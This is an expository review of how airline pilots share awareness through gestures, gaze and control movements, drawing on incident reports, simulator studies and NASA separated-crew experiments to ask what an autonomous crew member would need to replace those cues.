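# Non-verbal and visual cues between pilots and autonomous crew members in the cockpit

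## How crews share awareness, and what an autonomous crew member changes

The two pilots of an airliner learn a good deal about each other without speaking. One sees the other's hand move towards the landing-gear lever, follows the other's glance to a display, or notices that the other has not taken an expected action. A cue is anything other than speech that a crew member can see, hear or feel and use to infer another's action, state or intention.

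Engineers are developing autonomous crew members, systems that could take over part of the second pilot's job. Such a system acts on its own initiative and coordinates with the human pilot, whether or not it has a body. Software has no hands or gaze for the pilot to watch, so most of the familiar cues are lost unless designers replace them. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment and each other, need to work out which cues matter, how to replace them and how to tell whether the replacements work. Much of the evidence comes from human crews and from simulators.

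### Two pilots and what they need to know

In an airline crew, the pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring checks that work, talks to air traffic control and assists. This division can change when something goes wrong. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the example of a captain who hands the first officer both the flying and the radio, leaving the captain free to run a checklist or plan a change of destination.

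Pilots learn to work this way through crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to coordinate and to check each other. By the 1970s, jet engines and better avionics had made mechanical failure so much rarer that crews caused most new accidents. Shively and colleagues point to United Airlines flight 173, which ran out of fuel, and Eastern Air Lines flight 401, whose crew became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear indicator. In response, industry and government created the discipline in the 1980s, and major airlines introduced courses in the 1990s. Many early courses borrowed from business-school seminars on personality and leadership style. Pilots did not much like them, and it was hard to tell whether a change of attitude in the classroom affected behaviour on the flight deck. Trainers have since focused on behaviour that an instructor can see and grade during a full simulated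 flight.

One such behaviour is the "verbalize, verify, monitor" routine. A pilot taxiing at an unfamiliar airport says "I intend to turn right" well before the turn. The other pilot checks this against the cleared route and confirms it. Both then watch to see that the aircraft makes the turn. Only the first step strictly needs words, since the second pilot may confirm with a nod when the workload is high.

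The routine protects situation awareness, which has three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. During a fuel leak, a pilot who sees the left tank emptying faster than the right has reached the first level. The pilot reaches the second by recognising that the cause is a leak and not uneven consumption by the engines, and the third by working out that the fuel will not last to the destination and that the crew must land sooner. A pilot can fail at any level, for instance by diagnosing the leak correctly but still planning for the original airport.

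Shared awareness means that crew members agree, and are correct, about the things each needs to know for the joint task, including what the other is doing. Pilots can agree and both be wrong. If a controller clears a taxiing crew to turn right at the second junction and both pilots hear "first", they are about to enter the wrong taxiway. The two pilots also don't need identical pictures of the situation. A pilot monitoring who is busy with a weather report needs to know that the descent has begun, but doesn't need to know about every small correction of the controls.

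### Information that nobody sends

The two pilots get part of the information they need from callouts and briefings, and much of the rest from watching each other work. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, a report for NASA, called this consequential communication. He defined it as a by-product of one operator's goal-driven activity that an observer detects but the operator does not deliberately broadcast. He gives the example of a passenger in the front seat of a car. Hard braking suggests an obstacle, repeated glances at the mirror suggest a car close behind, and glances at street signs suggest that the driver is lost.

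A cue can be intentional or unintentional whether or not it uses words. Once the aircraft is climbing after takeoff, the captain tells the first officer to raise the gear, which is intentional speech. The first officer reaches for the lever only to raise the gear, but the captain sees the movement and learns that the order got through. This is consequential communication. If the first officer instead pointed at a warning light to draw the captain's attention, the gesture would be silent but intentional. Segal also allows for speech that informs someone it was not meant for, as when the first officer overhears the captain on the radio.

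On this definition, an action becomes communication only when someone sees it and knows the task well enough to interpret it. By Segal's own account, a reach that nobody sees communicates nothing, so his broader claim that people who share a workspace cannot avoid communicating, since even inaction has a meaning, is too strong if taken literally. He bases that claim partly on pilots' own incident reports. Crew resource management courses set a stricter standard, teaching that communication has not occurred until the receiver gives feedback. A pilot who moves a lever usually gets no feedback. Consequential communication therefore takes no extra effort and leaves the voice channel free, but the actor cannot be sure that anyone received it. For that reason, crews use it alongside callouts so that each covers gaps in the other.

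### Automation, autonomy and the second seat

Airliners have long had autopilots, but few pilots would consider one a colleague. Researchers in human-autonomy teaming, who study people and machines working as a team, try to define what a machine would need for people to see it as a teammate. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes automation as technology that does a narrow, well-defined job within limits that its designer or operator set beforehand. It describes autonomy as technology that can make decisions independently of human control, has some authority to direct its own actions, and could respond to situations nobody designed it for. The paper compares an autopilot with an autonomous drone flying as a fighter pilot's wingman. The pilot's life may depend on either, but the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, and has to trust that the wingman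 will help when needed.

The line between automation and autonomy is nonetheless disputed, and Lyons and colleagues place it "in the eye of the human beholder". They argue that all machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the difference lies in how well a person can predict the machine and whether the person begins to reason about its goals. Other definitions are based on the machine's role. Under one that Lyons and colleagues quote, a technology counts as autonomy if it can do both the task work and the teamwork of a human teammate. The definition of a human-autonomy team that Shively and colleagues adopt requires only people and "automated systems" that must collaborate to succeed, which would include a good deal of what Lyons and colleagues call automation.

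The dispute matters less for the design of cues than it might seem, because pilots need cues whenever they cannot predict a machine's next action, and that can happen with quite simple software. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants complied twice as often with a route planner's proposals for a drone when they could see the reasons for re-routing. This suggests that visible reasons change how people work with a machine, although compliance is different from awareness and people can comply with a bad proposal.

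The number of traditional crew cues still available to a pilot depends on who or what does the second pilot's work. A pilot with a human partner in the next seat can hear the partner speak, see their posture, gaze and reach, and hear and feel the controls move. If the partner is elsewhere, such as at a ground station, the pilot gets only what the equipment transmits. Segal observed that people at separate stations interact directly with the machine, and with each other only through it.

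A pilot can see a human colleague reach for a control before anything changes. Software with no body gives no such cue, so the pilot sees only the results, such as a changed number or an aircraft that has started to turn. In their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) warn that an automatic manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft could surprise a pilot who is alone at the controls.

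The remaining possibility is embodiment, which means giving the autonomous crew member a physical or virtual body that the pilot can see, such as a robot arm or an animated figure. A back-driven control, a lever or stick that moves when the automation gives a command, gives the pilot some of the same information without a body. Segal's definition fits some of these movements better than others. When a robot arm actually pushes the lever, its movement is a by-product of its work, much like a first officer's. If the software sets the value electronically and the arm moves only so that the pilot will notice, the movement is closer to a pointing gesture, and the designer has to decide when it should happen and what it should look like.

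### Reduced crews in late 2026

Reduced-crew operations means flying with fewer than today's two pilots for part or all of a flight. The proposal closest to airline service is extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot from takeoff to landing. European rules currently require two pilots in commercial air transport for all turbojet aeroplanes and for aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

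Rutten and colleagues, at the Dutch and German aerospace centres, drew on published research, industry interviews, a large pilot survey and two experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that safety equal to that of normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated". The main obstacles were noticing when the pilot flying is incapacitated, cross-checking, and sleep inertia, the impairment after waking that can last up to 35 minutes.

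The first two are largely about cues. A co-pilot can notice illogical inputs, closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can then ask a question. In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice. The average was about 90 seconds, which Rutten and colleagues use as the benchmark for any replacement. They found no sensor system that matched a human. Software that looks for illogical inputs would be slow in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods, and a cabin attendant who looks in every 15 minutes would often be slower still. As for cross-checking, one pilot flying alone in the simulator chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together.

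Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower in one of the experiments, and crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest as well as they did without one. That comparison is weak evidence of safety, though, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also reported trouble working as a crew again after an interrupted rest, and 80 per cent reported high fatigue during the single-pilot stretch.

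The report concludes that proof is lacking. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they plan, and nobody tested an autonomous crew member in the empty seat. EASA therefore limits the finding to current cockpit design. It now wants the benefit of new cockpit technology proven with two pilots aboard, and says a later "Smart Cockpit", able to monitor the crew's alertness and reduce its workload, might support new ways of operating. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025, months before the report appeared. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's automation project Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for some years.

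The push for fewer pilots on long-haul flights comes from aircraft manufacturers. Airlines have been divided. Cathay Pacific had discussed the idea with manufacturers, while Air France's chief executive said single-pilot flying was not a priority, according to Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). Advocates also argue that the change would reduce fatigue, according to Francis (2025) in *RCO Update*, written for the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that opposes the change. The savings are less certain than either side tends to assume. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on flying hours.

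Pilots' unions lead the opposition. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined their campaign in December 2026, which it announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions acknowledge that they have jobs to protect. Their safety case, set out in ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*, is that one pilot flies while the other monitors, and that the two cross-check decisions, share the workload when problems arise and can each take over from the other. The EASA study supports the unions on cross-checking and incapacitation.

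In the United States, the current dispute concerns small business jets. In September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number of aircraft at about 1,250. The agency cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). A month later, FAA head Bryan Bedford backed a search for alternatives, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026). One candidate is a supplemental type certificate, which is FAA approval to modify an existing aircraft design.

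AI assistants are arriving first in general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) counts more than a dozen companies developing AI products for cockpits, and some general-aviation products are already on sale. Daedalean's PilotEye uses computer vision to detect hazards and help the pilot avoid collisions, so it is closer to a lookout aid than to a crew member. Merlin Pilot is closer to an autonomous crew member. Its maker presents it as a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight to follow. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes cockpit decision aids that developers showed at an EASA event in Cologne. EASA is also writing rules on trustworthy AI that build on its guidance for machine learning, and its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the main steps for 2027 and 2028.

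## Listing the cues that pilots take from each other

Designers need to know what a second pilot conveys without speaking before they can replace it. Researchers have four main ways of finding out. They can read incident reports, which contain only the cues that pilots noticed and thought worth writing down, usually because something had gone wrong. They can film crews and code their movements, which records habits that no pilot would think to mention, but not how the other pilot interpreted them. They can interview pilots, who can explain what a gesture meant but may have forgotten, or never noticed, the glance that made them act. Or they can observe from the cockpit, where they see the whole scene, but only once, and have to decide on the spot what to write down.

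Recordings of speech alone are not enough to identify these cues. Segal reports what the researcher Wiener observed in the cockpit of a Boeing 757 flying from Atlanta to Washington. From the climb until the crew began preparing to arrive, neither pilot spoke to the other, and each worked at a separate computer keypad. A transcript of that period would be blank whether or not the pilots were watching each other.

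So far researchers have done this work with all-human crews, some on real flights and most in simulators.

### Cues in incident reports

Segal began with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots voluntarily send accounts of irregular events. He searched the 35,151 full records received since January 1986 and left out 67,987 short-form records, which contained no narrative. He found accounts of crews using information other than speech in 424 of the full records, about 1.2 per cent. That figure is a minimum, and it is a poor measure of how often pilots rely on such cues, because some pilots know the reporting system better than others and a pilot who reads a colleague's hand movement correctly usually has no incident to report.

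In one of the reports, an airliner was cruising at 35,000 feet when a horn warned of low cabin pressure. Before the captain could silence the horn and analyse the problem, the first officer had pulled the throttles to idle, extended the speed brakes and set the transponder to the emergency code. The captain complained afterwards that there had been no discussion. Segal points out that the captain could see what the first officer was doing and knew why from the horn. In Segal's view, the only thing missing was a discussion of whether this was the right procedure. This reading is a little generous, because the captain also wrote that the aircraft was well below 35,000 feet before it was clear to him that an emergency descent had begun. The cues were all available, but the first officer acted faster than the captain could interpret them.

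In another report, a first officer noticed that the captain had become unresponsive. The first officer knew that the captain controlled his diabetes by diet and told him to eat, and the captain recovered within minutes. The cue was that an expected activity had stopped, and it was useful only because the first officer knew what a captain should have been doing and what might be wrong with this one. An autonomous crew member gives no natural equivalent, since idle software can look exactly like crashed software.

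A pilot can miss a visible cue when there is good reason to look elsewhere. During one takeoff, a captain was watching a light aircraft ahead and didn't see the first officer adjust the stabiliser, the tail surface that balances the aircraft nose-up or nose-down. The new setting triggered a horn, which the captain misunderstood and responded to by starting to reduce power to abandon the takeoff. The first officer and the second officer, who both knew about the adjustment, told the captain that it was too late to stop.

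Sometimes a pilot sees another pilot change a setting but cannot see the new value. One pilot watched a first officer change a radio frequency, but the first officer's hand, resting on a nearby knob, covered the display. The pilot lifted the hand and saw that the frequency was wrong.

### Twelve crews and three checklists

Incident reports cannot show how often pilots look at each other, or whether the design of the cockpit affects it. To study that, Segal reused video that two other researchers, Palmer and Degani, had recorded at NASA in 1990 for a comparison of checklists. Twenty-four pilots from one US airline, paired into 12 crews, flew a simulated twin-engine airliner. Four crews used each of three designs:

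- **Paper:** the pilot monitoring read the items from a printed card or booklet.
- **Electronic manual:** the list appeared on a touch screen. The pilot monitoring touched every item, and the software then checked whether the crew had really done it.
- **Electronic automatic:** the software checked about 70 per cent of the items itself, and the pilot dealt with whatever was incomplete or beyond its sensors.

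Segal analysed the last flight, on which birds struck the aircraft just after it took off from San Francisco. A fire warning came on for nine seconds, and both engines lost performance, the right one badly. The crew had to return and land.

Three coders went through the video and timed four kinds of action: looking across at the other pilot's checklist display, touching one's own display, pointing at it, and pointing out of the window. Coding gestures is difficult. In 1972, Chapanis and colleagues filmed pairs of people assembling a product but gave up on coding their gestures because they could find no practical way to quantify them. Segal's coders were not reliable when they worked alone, so they worked together and settled unclear moments by consensus. They measured time rather than the number of touches because some pilots withdrew the hand after each item while others let it hover over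 the screen throughout.

Crews with the manual electronic list showed significantly more visible activity than crews with paper. In those crews, the pilot flying also spent more time looking across at their colleague's screen than pilots flying with either of the other two designs. On average, pilots in all three groups looked across for only 2.4 per cent of the flight, but in nine of the 12 crews a look followed a touch more often than expected by chance. When the pilot flying looked across, the pilot monitoring was touching the screen 60 per cent of the time with the manual list, 72 per cent with the automatic one and 12.5 per cent with paper.

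Segal takes this as evidence that pilots were following each other's work and not just reading each other's screens. But crews also read checklists aloud, and a spoken item could have prompted the look. Segal's analysis of the sequence of actions covered only silent ones, so it cannot separate the effect of the reach from that of the voice. Pilots may also have looked at the screen because it changed when someone touched it.

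He found that the rate of speech between the pilots was about the same in all three groups, so the extra movement did not change how much they talked. But it may have changed what they said. In an earlier analysis of the same flights, crews with the automatic list made more remarks about the cockpit using words such as "this", "that" or "here", which a listener can understand only by seeing what the speaker means. Pilots with paper had less in front of them to refer to.

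Segal had expected the automatic list to produce less visible activity than the manual one, since the software did most of the checking, but the difference was not significant. He suspects that much of the touching in both groups went on managing the checklist, by turning pages and working through menus. If so, a colleague watching would have learned little about the aircraft. The automatic list also shifted activity towards the emergency. Its crews did the smallest share of their talking and touching during the routine checklist and the largest share after the bird strike, when they had the least attention to spare.

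Nobody could establish which crews flew better. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit rated the automatic crews highest for communication and decision-making, at 4.3 out of 5, against about 3.8 for the manual crews and 3.9 for the paper crews. Mosier, another researcher who studied the same flights, counted shutting down an engine as an error and reached nearly the opposite result. Three of the four automatic crews shut one down, compared with two of the manual crews and one of the paper crews, though one of the automatic crews restarted it immediately. Two former captains also rated the video, but they gave almost everyone a three. Segal noted that if the best response was to land quickly, the electronic lists again did better, because five of the six fastest crews used them.

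With four crews per design, these disagreements are not surprising. As Segal acknowledges, they leave the link between seeing a colleague's actions and flying safely unproven. The study also probably undercounted how often pilots looked, because the cameras behind them missed any glance made without turning the head, and the coders ignored looks at the overhead panel and the console between the seats. Segal recommended using eye trackers and more cameras in the next study.

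### How pilots use pointing and gaze

Conversation analysts work on a much smaller scale, transcribing a few seconds of talk and movement in enough detail to show the order of events. Auvinen (2009), in *Achievement of Intersubjectivity in Airline Cockpit Interaction*, recorded more than 60 hours of Finnair crews training in an Airbus A320 simulator and analysed about 26 of those hours. She studied moments when the two pilots briefly understood the situation differently, and how they recovered.

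In one case, a commander was reading out the systems that a hydraulic failure had disabled, then used the standard phrase to ask to clear the page from the display. Repeating the phrase means yes, but there is no standard phrase for no. The co-pilot pointed at the display, then pointed again, closer to it, while saying that the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, were missing from the readout. The commander read them out. Auvinen suggests that pointing came first because it is quicker than composing a sentence and gives a colleague the chance to notice a mistake before anyone has to correct it aloud. A designer who worked only from the written procedures would miss this cue, because the co-pilot used it to fill a gap in them.

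In another case, the cue was a missing reply. Air traffic control told a crew to descend to 2,500 feet. The co-pilot, who was responsible for the radio, did not answer but after 2.7 seconds told the commander to set the new altitude. The commander pointed at the co-pilot and then asked the co-pilot to do the talking. Auvinen collected nine such reminders, in which one pilot noticed that the other had not done an expected task. They are consistent with the case of the diabetic captain in Segal's search and suggest that pilots also use inaction as a cue in more ordinary lapses.

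Pilots can point more or less insistently. *Seeing the point*, a study of gesture in airline cockpits, describes how they vary where they point in relation to the target and the other pilot's field of vision. This makes the gesture easier or harder to notice and affects how soon the other pilot is expected to attend to it. In *Looking for action*, Nevile (2010) studied video from scheduled passenger flights and found that during planned, predictable work pilots keep their eyes on the instruments and windows, which he calls the "home position". When a pilot turns to look at the other's face, the talk is usually unscripted. The pilots may be chatting, or they may need to negotiate something that the procedures did not anticipate.

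These studies explain how cues work, but they are weaker evidence of how common the cues are. Auvinen chose her examples because something had gone slightly wrong in them. Her cameras, like Segal's, were behind the pilots, so she often had to infer where someone was looking from the angle of the head. The same gesture could also mean different things to the two people involved. She suggests that a pilot may point at a colleague to hand over a task, while the colleague, expecting an answer, first sees an interruption.

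Most of this pointing is spontaneous, but crews also use it as a formal check. One of the reports in Segal's search describes an engine shutdown in which the captain put a hand on the control that stops the number 2 engine and feathers its propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air. The captain named the control. The first officer looked down, verified that the hand was in the right place and called "pull". The pause let the first officer see exactly what the captain intended before anything irreversible happened. An ordinary reach gives a colleague the same chance, but for much less time and only if they happen to be looking.

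Checking each other this way can distract pilots from other tasks. While the first officer was watching the captain's hands, the crew flew past their destination and then landed at the wrong airport. Segal concludes that designers should put critical actions where the whole crew can see them and keep unimportant ones from drawing attention. His evidence is one striking incident and some small differences in a simulator, but his conclusion is hard to disagree with.

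### Helicopter crews who cannot see each other well

In some US Army helicopters, the pilots sit one behind the other, and at night crews often fly with night-vision goggles and little light in the cockpit. These conditions make it harder to see what the other pilot is doing. Katz, Kambe and colleagues (2006), in *Nonverbal Communication and Aircrew Coordination in Army Aviation*, reviewed the literature to find out how much this matters. An Army safety spokesman had attributed 80 per cent of accidents to human error, and two-thirds of those to failures of crew coordination. The Army's coordination training, however, dealt almost entirely with speech, and any teaching on gestures and eye contact depended on what the instructor knew.

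The review gives examples of what crews do:

- The pilot at the controls looks across to check that the other pilot has found the right switch, or has selected the right display.
- A pilot gives a thumbs up or thumbs down within the other's view.
- A pilot taps the airspeed or altitude instrument to draw attention to it.
- A pilot points at the fuel gauge as a reminder to start or finish a check of fuel consumption.
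- A pilot who has just taken control moves the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor, slightly to one side to confirm it.

The last of these could still work in darkness and tandem seating if the two sticks are linked, because the other pilot can feel it. The rest work only if that pilot can see a hand or a head.

Army crew members had said informally that goggles and tandem seats harmed coordination, but Katz and colleagues found no study that had measured the effect. One of them had asked Army aviators, through a safety magazine, to send in their own examples. Such appeals are an easy way to lengthen a list of cues, though pilots are more likely to report gestures that they make on purpose and remember. For measurement, Katz and colleagues recommend simulators, with video and expert observers. They also suggest borrowing a coding scheme from air traffic control that records the topic of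 each message, its grammatical form (such as a question or a command) and whether the person used words, gestures or both.

Katz and colleagues also proposed an experiment in which crews who knew each other would fly one simulator session normally and another with a barrier that partly blocked their view of each other. They thought the best-coordinated crews might suffer most, because those crews would be relying most on what they could see. If so, a designer who tested an autonomous crew member only with pilots who had just met might underestimate what the software fails to provide. NASA later separated airline crews in simulators, for reasons related to reduced-crew operations.

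A more recent University of Limerick paper on airline crews, *Strategic Human Resource Management, Training and Design for Future Flight Operations* (2025), similarly finds that non-verbal communication between pilots reinforces much of what they communicate, and argues that designers of human-machine crews should learn from it. If a gesture mostly reinforces what the crew also says, a pilot who loses the gesture may still get the message, but loses a way of checking that the other person understood it and is acting on it correctly. Giving software a voice would therefore replace only part of what a second pilot provides.

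### Lowering the landing gear, movement by movement

In Segal's example of raising the gear after takeoff, the captain picks up one cue, the first officer's reach. Lowering the gear on approach can offer several more. The pilot flying calls "gear down" and the pilot monitoring moves the lever. The table below breaks this action into separate movements, as a worked example and not as experimental data. The last column assumes that software does the pilot monitoring's job by sending an electronic command, and that the designer has added nothing to make this visible.

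| What the pilot monitoring visibly does | What the pilot flying infers | Error it could expose | What remains if software sends the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the airspeed | My colleague is checking that we are slow enough | Lowering the gear above its speed limit | Nothing visible, even if the software makes the same check |
| Moves a hand towards the gear lever | My colleague heard the call and is acting on it | A misheard call, or a hand heading for the flap lever | Nothing before the command takes effect |
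| Rests the hand on the lever | This is the right control, and it is about to move | The wrong lever, or the right lever too early | No pause in which to say "stop" |
| Moves the lever down | The command has gone in | A lever moved the wrong way or not far enough | Possibly a lever that stays up while the gear goes down |
| Looks at the gear lights | My colleague is confirming that the wheels have locked | A wheel that has not locked, or a forgotten check | The lights, the noise and the extra drag, which the pilot must now check alone |
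| Does nothing after the call | My colleague did not hear, is busy or is unwell | A missed call or an incapacitated pilot | Lights that do not change, which could mean that the software is waiting, did not receive the request or has failed |

Almost everything in the last column comes after the command. Segal makes the same point with an imaginary aircraft that pilots control by thought. Even if the technology worked perfectly, a co-pilot could learn what the other pilot had done only from the aircraft's response, when it would be too late to prevent a mistake. The delay is tolerable when the landing gear is lowered at a normal speed, because the crew usually has time to notice that a light has not come on. It would be much more serious for an engine shutdown, because seeing the other pilot's hand on the control is a colleague's last chance to object.

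Touch screens already remove some of these cues, even with two human pilots. On a traditional panel, some switches flip and others turn or pull, so a colleague can tell something about the action from the pilot's movement. On a touch screen every action is a press, and switching a system on looks the same as switching it off. The colleague can still see roughly where the pilot is pressing, but has to read the display to know what the pilot is doing.

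Human cues are not always worth copying, though. In another of Segal's incident reports, a crew abandoned a landing and climbed away. The first officer moved the flap lever, as the captain would have expected, but apparently to the wrong position. The nose rose more than 35 degrees and the speed fell to about 80 knots. Both pilots had to push forward on the controls with all their strength, and the captain had to shout twice before the flight engineer raised the flaps. Anyone who saw the first officer's hand on the lever could reasonably have concluded that the flaps were set correctly. A clear display of the flaps' actual position would have been more useful to the captain than the sight of the hand.

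## What is lost when crew members cannot see each other

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center went further than the barrier that Katz and colleagues had proposed, and put two human pilots in separate simulated cockpits. They were studying the idea of an airliner with only a captain on board and a first officer on the ground who would help when something went wrong, and they wanted to know what the two would lose by not sitting together. The results are relevant to autonomous crew members because software, like a colleague in another room, works out of the pilot's sight.

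### Two cockpits and an intercom

Lachter and colleagues ran the first study in 2012 and published it in 2014. Pilots flew difficult scenarios in which they had to consider diverting to another airport, sitting either side by side in a simple simulator or in two synchronised cockpits with an open intercom. Ligda, Fischer and colleagues, who ran the follow-up, summarise the results in *Effectiveness of Advanced Collaboration Tools on Crew Communication in Reduced Crew Operations*. Separation made no difference to flight performance, but the video recordings showed more confusion when the pilots were apart, both about what the other pilot had done or was planning to do and about where to find information on the charts and briefing papers.

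Johnson adds, in the 2015 research overview *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, that there were "many more" incidents of confusion about the other pilot's actions when the pilots were separated. Most pilots preferred flying together, and they rated the separated flights worse for safety, communication and coordination. NASA's slides on the programme also list a lack of acknowledgements between the separated pilots.

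Each pilot could still see a setting after the other had changed it, because the cockpits were synchronised, but could not see the other pilot's hand moving towards the knob.

Some of the increase in confused moments may be doubts that had always existed but now had to be spoken, since an observer can count confusion only when it shows. Two pilots sitting together can settle a doubt with a glance that nobody would record as confusion, whereas separated pilots have to ask. Having to ask is still a loss, because it takes time and a pilot must first realise that there is something to ask about.

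People have used these results to support opposite conclusions. *Human factors engineering research on single pilot operations for large commercial aircraft* (2021), a Chinese review, presents the equal flight performance as a sign that separation matters less than expected. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) cites the confusion as evidence that coordination suffers, and adds that putting the lost cues into words would give pilots an impractical number of extra tasks. The confusion is the more useful finding for a designer, because a crew can fly accurately for some time after their shared awareness has broken down. For example, an autopilot will hold a heading even when only one pilot knows who selected it.

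Performance may also have held up because pilots follow much of each other's work through the instruments, which they could still see. *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Stasch, Hilla and Mack in which pairs shared a simulated flying task on a desktop computer. The person monitoring looked at the tracking display, which showed how well the other was steering, for longer than the person steering did. This is weak evidence about airline crews, because most of the 28 participants were officer cadets and only half had flown before. Better evidence is scarce. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) includes observing the other pilot in its definition of monitoring, but identifies significant gaps in what is known about effective scanning by whole crews.

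### Six indicators, a video feed and shared charts

NASA then built tools to give separated pilots back some of what they had lost. Ligda and colleagues tested them with 36 airline pilots, who formed 18 crews. Each crew flew six scenarios in a high-fidelity Boeing 737 simulator, two in each of three conditions, for a total of 108 flights:

- **Together:** both pilots sat in the cockpit, as they do today.
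- **Apart, with an intercom:** the captain started the flight alone and asked for help soon after the first problem arose. The first officer then assisted from a ground station with its own synchronised set of controls.
- **Apart, with an intercom and the new tools:** the procedure was the same, but the tools came on when the captain asked for help.

The main tool was a set of six indicators. Three, for speed, heading and altitude, sat below the matching knobs on the panel where pilots set the autopilot's targets. A fourth showed who was the pilot flying. The other two were for the radio and the keypad of the flight management computer, which stores the route. On the ground, all six appeared in one window of a touch screen.

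Suppose the captain is the pilot flying and slows the aircraft to 250 knots:

1. The captain starts turning the speed knob. A downward arrow appears on the speed indicator in the cockpit and on the ground, and a voice at both stations announces "speed".
2. The captain stops turning the knob, and the indicators show "250".
3. The colours show whose job this is. Each pilot sees their own duties in green and their partner's in white, so the speed indicator is green for the captain and white for the first officer. The keypad indicator has the opposite colours, because the first officer is the pilot monitoring.
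4. If the first officer is to take over the flying, the first officer has to make the switch, and the colours swap at both stations. The captain cannot hand over the aircraft to someone who has not accepted it.

The arrow appears while the knob is still moving, so the other pilot gets notice slightly earlier than from a changed number, but later than from seeing a hand reach for the knob. The indicators also covered only some of the work, and none showed a pilot moving the flap lever or the landing-gear lever.

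The video feed, from a camera at the side of each station, was meant to fill some of these gaps by letting the pilots see each other. To address the confusion about where to find information, each pilot had an electronic flight bag, a computer that replaces paper charts, and could switch between a private view and a shared one. In the shared view, either pilot could open a chart or zoom in on part of it, and the other saw the same thing. The captain could also see the weather and traffic map from the ground station.

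Every crew dealt with every problem, and there were no accidents. Ligda and colleagues found no significant difference between the three conditions in how the aircraft flew, how much fuel it used or how long the crew took. The crews chose the same airport as the experts in 28 of 36 flights when the pilots were together, 29 of 36 when they had only the intercom and 28 of 36 when they had the tools.

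These results do not show that the three arrangements are equally safe. The scenarios varied widely, which would have hidden small effects, and the tools were prototypes being tested for the first time. Each flight also ended once the crew had made its final decision about the last problem, so a misunderstanding had little time to lead to a flying error.

### Whether more talk is better

The tools did affect how the separated crews talked. The table shows the averages for each flight, counted from the captain's request for help. A unit is roughly one clause.

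| Measure | Intercom only | Intercom and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent talking to each other | 6 min 40 s | 7 min 56 s |
| Share of the time spent talking | 43% | 49% |
| Units of speech | 173.81 | 198.06 |
| Units per minute | 11.16 | 12.12 |
| Time to deal with all the problems | 15 min 34 s | 16 min 20 s |

Only the 76-second difference in talking time was statistically significant (F(1,17) = 7.98, p = .01). Johnson reports that crews with the tools also exchanged content "at a greater rate", but the difference in units per minute could easily be due to chance.

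Ligda and colleagues also had four coders sort units of the pilots' speech into five categories: acknowledgements, decisions, the situation, the crew's own actions and knowledge, and task management. With the tools, acknowledgements and decision-making made up a larger share of the talk. Without the tools, crews spent more of it describing the situation and what each pilot was doing. Ligda and colleagues suggest that pilots who could already see this information had less need to describe it and could concentrate on deciding what to do.

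That is plausible, but the shift was small. The chi-square test gave a highly significant result (18.65, p < .001) largely because it covered 13,324 units of speech. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is only about 0.04 for the same data. The test also treats every unit as independent, although remarks from the same crew in the same conversation are not. Crews with the tools produced about 14 per cent more units overall, so they probably said about as much about the situation and their actions as crews without them. The tools seem to have added talk about decisions without greatly reducing other talk.

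The extra talk may help. Ligda and colleagues cite earlier research in which the better crews talked more about plans and strategies during an emergency. More acknowledgements are useful too, since separated crews in the first NASA study made too few of them. But consequential communication leaves the voice channel free, and a replacement that adds more than a minute of talk to a 16-minute emergency loses some of that advantage. Some of the talk may have come from the extra procedures that went with the tools, or from their novelty.

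Ligda and colleagues compared only the two separated conditions and did not record how the same crews talked when they sat together, so it is unclear whether the tools made the conversation more or less like that of an ordinary crew. The extra talk did not lead to measurably better decisions. The coders also counted communication problems, such as requests to repeat something and misunderstandings that the pilots had apparently missed, but these made up less than 1 per cent of the talk in both conditions, too little to analyse. The study therefore does not show whether the tools reduced the confusion that NASA had built them to reduce.

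*Toward Single Pilot Operations* (Lachter, Brandt and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper on the same 18 crews, reports that pilots liked the tools reasonably well but still preferred having a colleague beside them. Many captains found the video feed distracting at times. Ligda and colleagues attributed this to the ground station, which was full of displays the captains had not trained on. A few pilots would have preferred a view of the main instrument panels, where they could watch the other pilot operating the controls. Pilots also repeatedly asked for fewer voice announcements. An announcement for every change of speed, heading and altitude is hard to ignore, whereas a pilot can usually disregard the routine hand movements of a colleague in the next seat.

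### The same display and different conclusions

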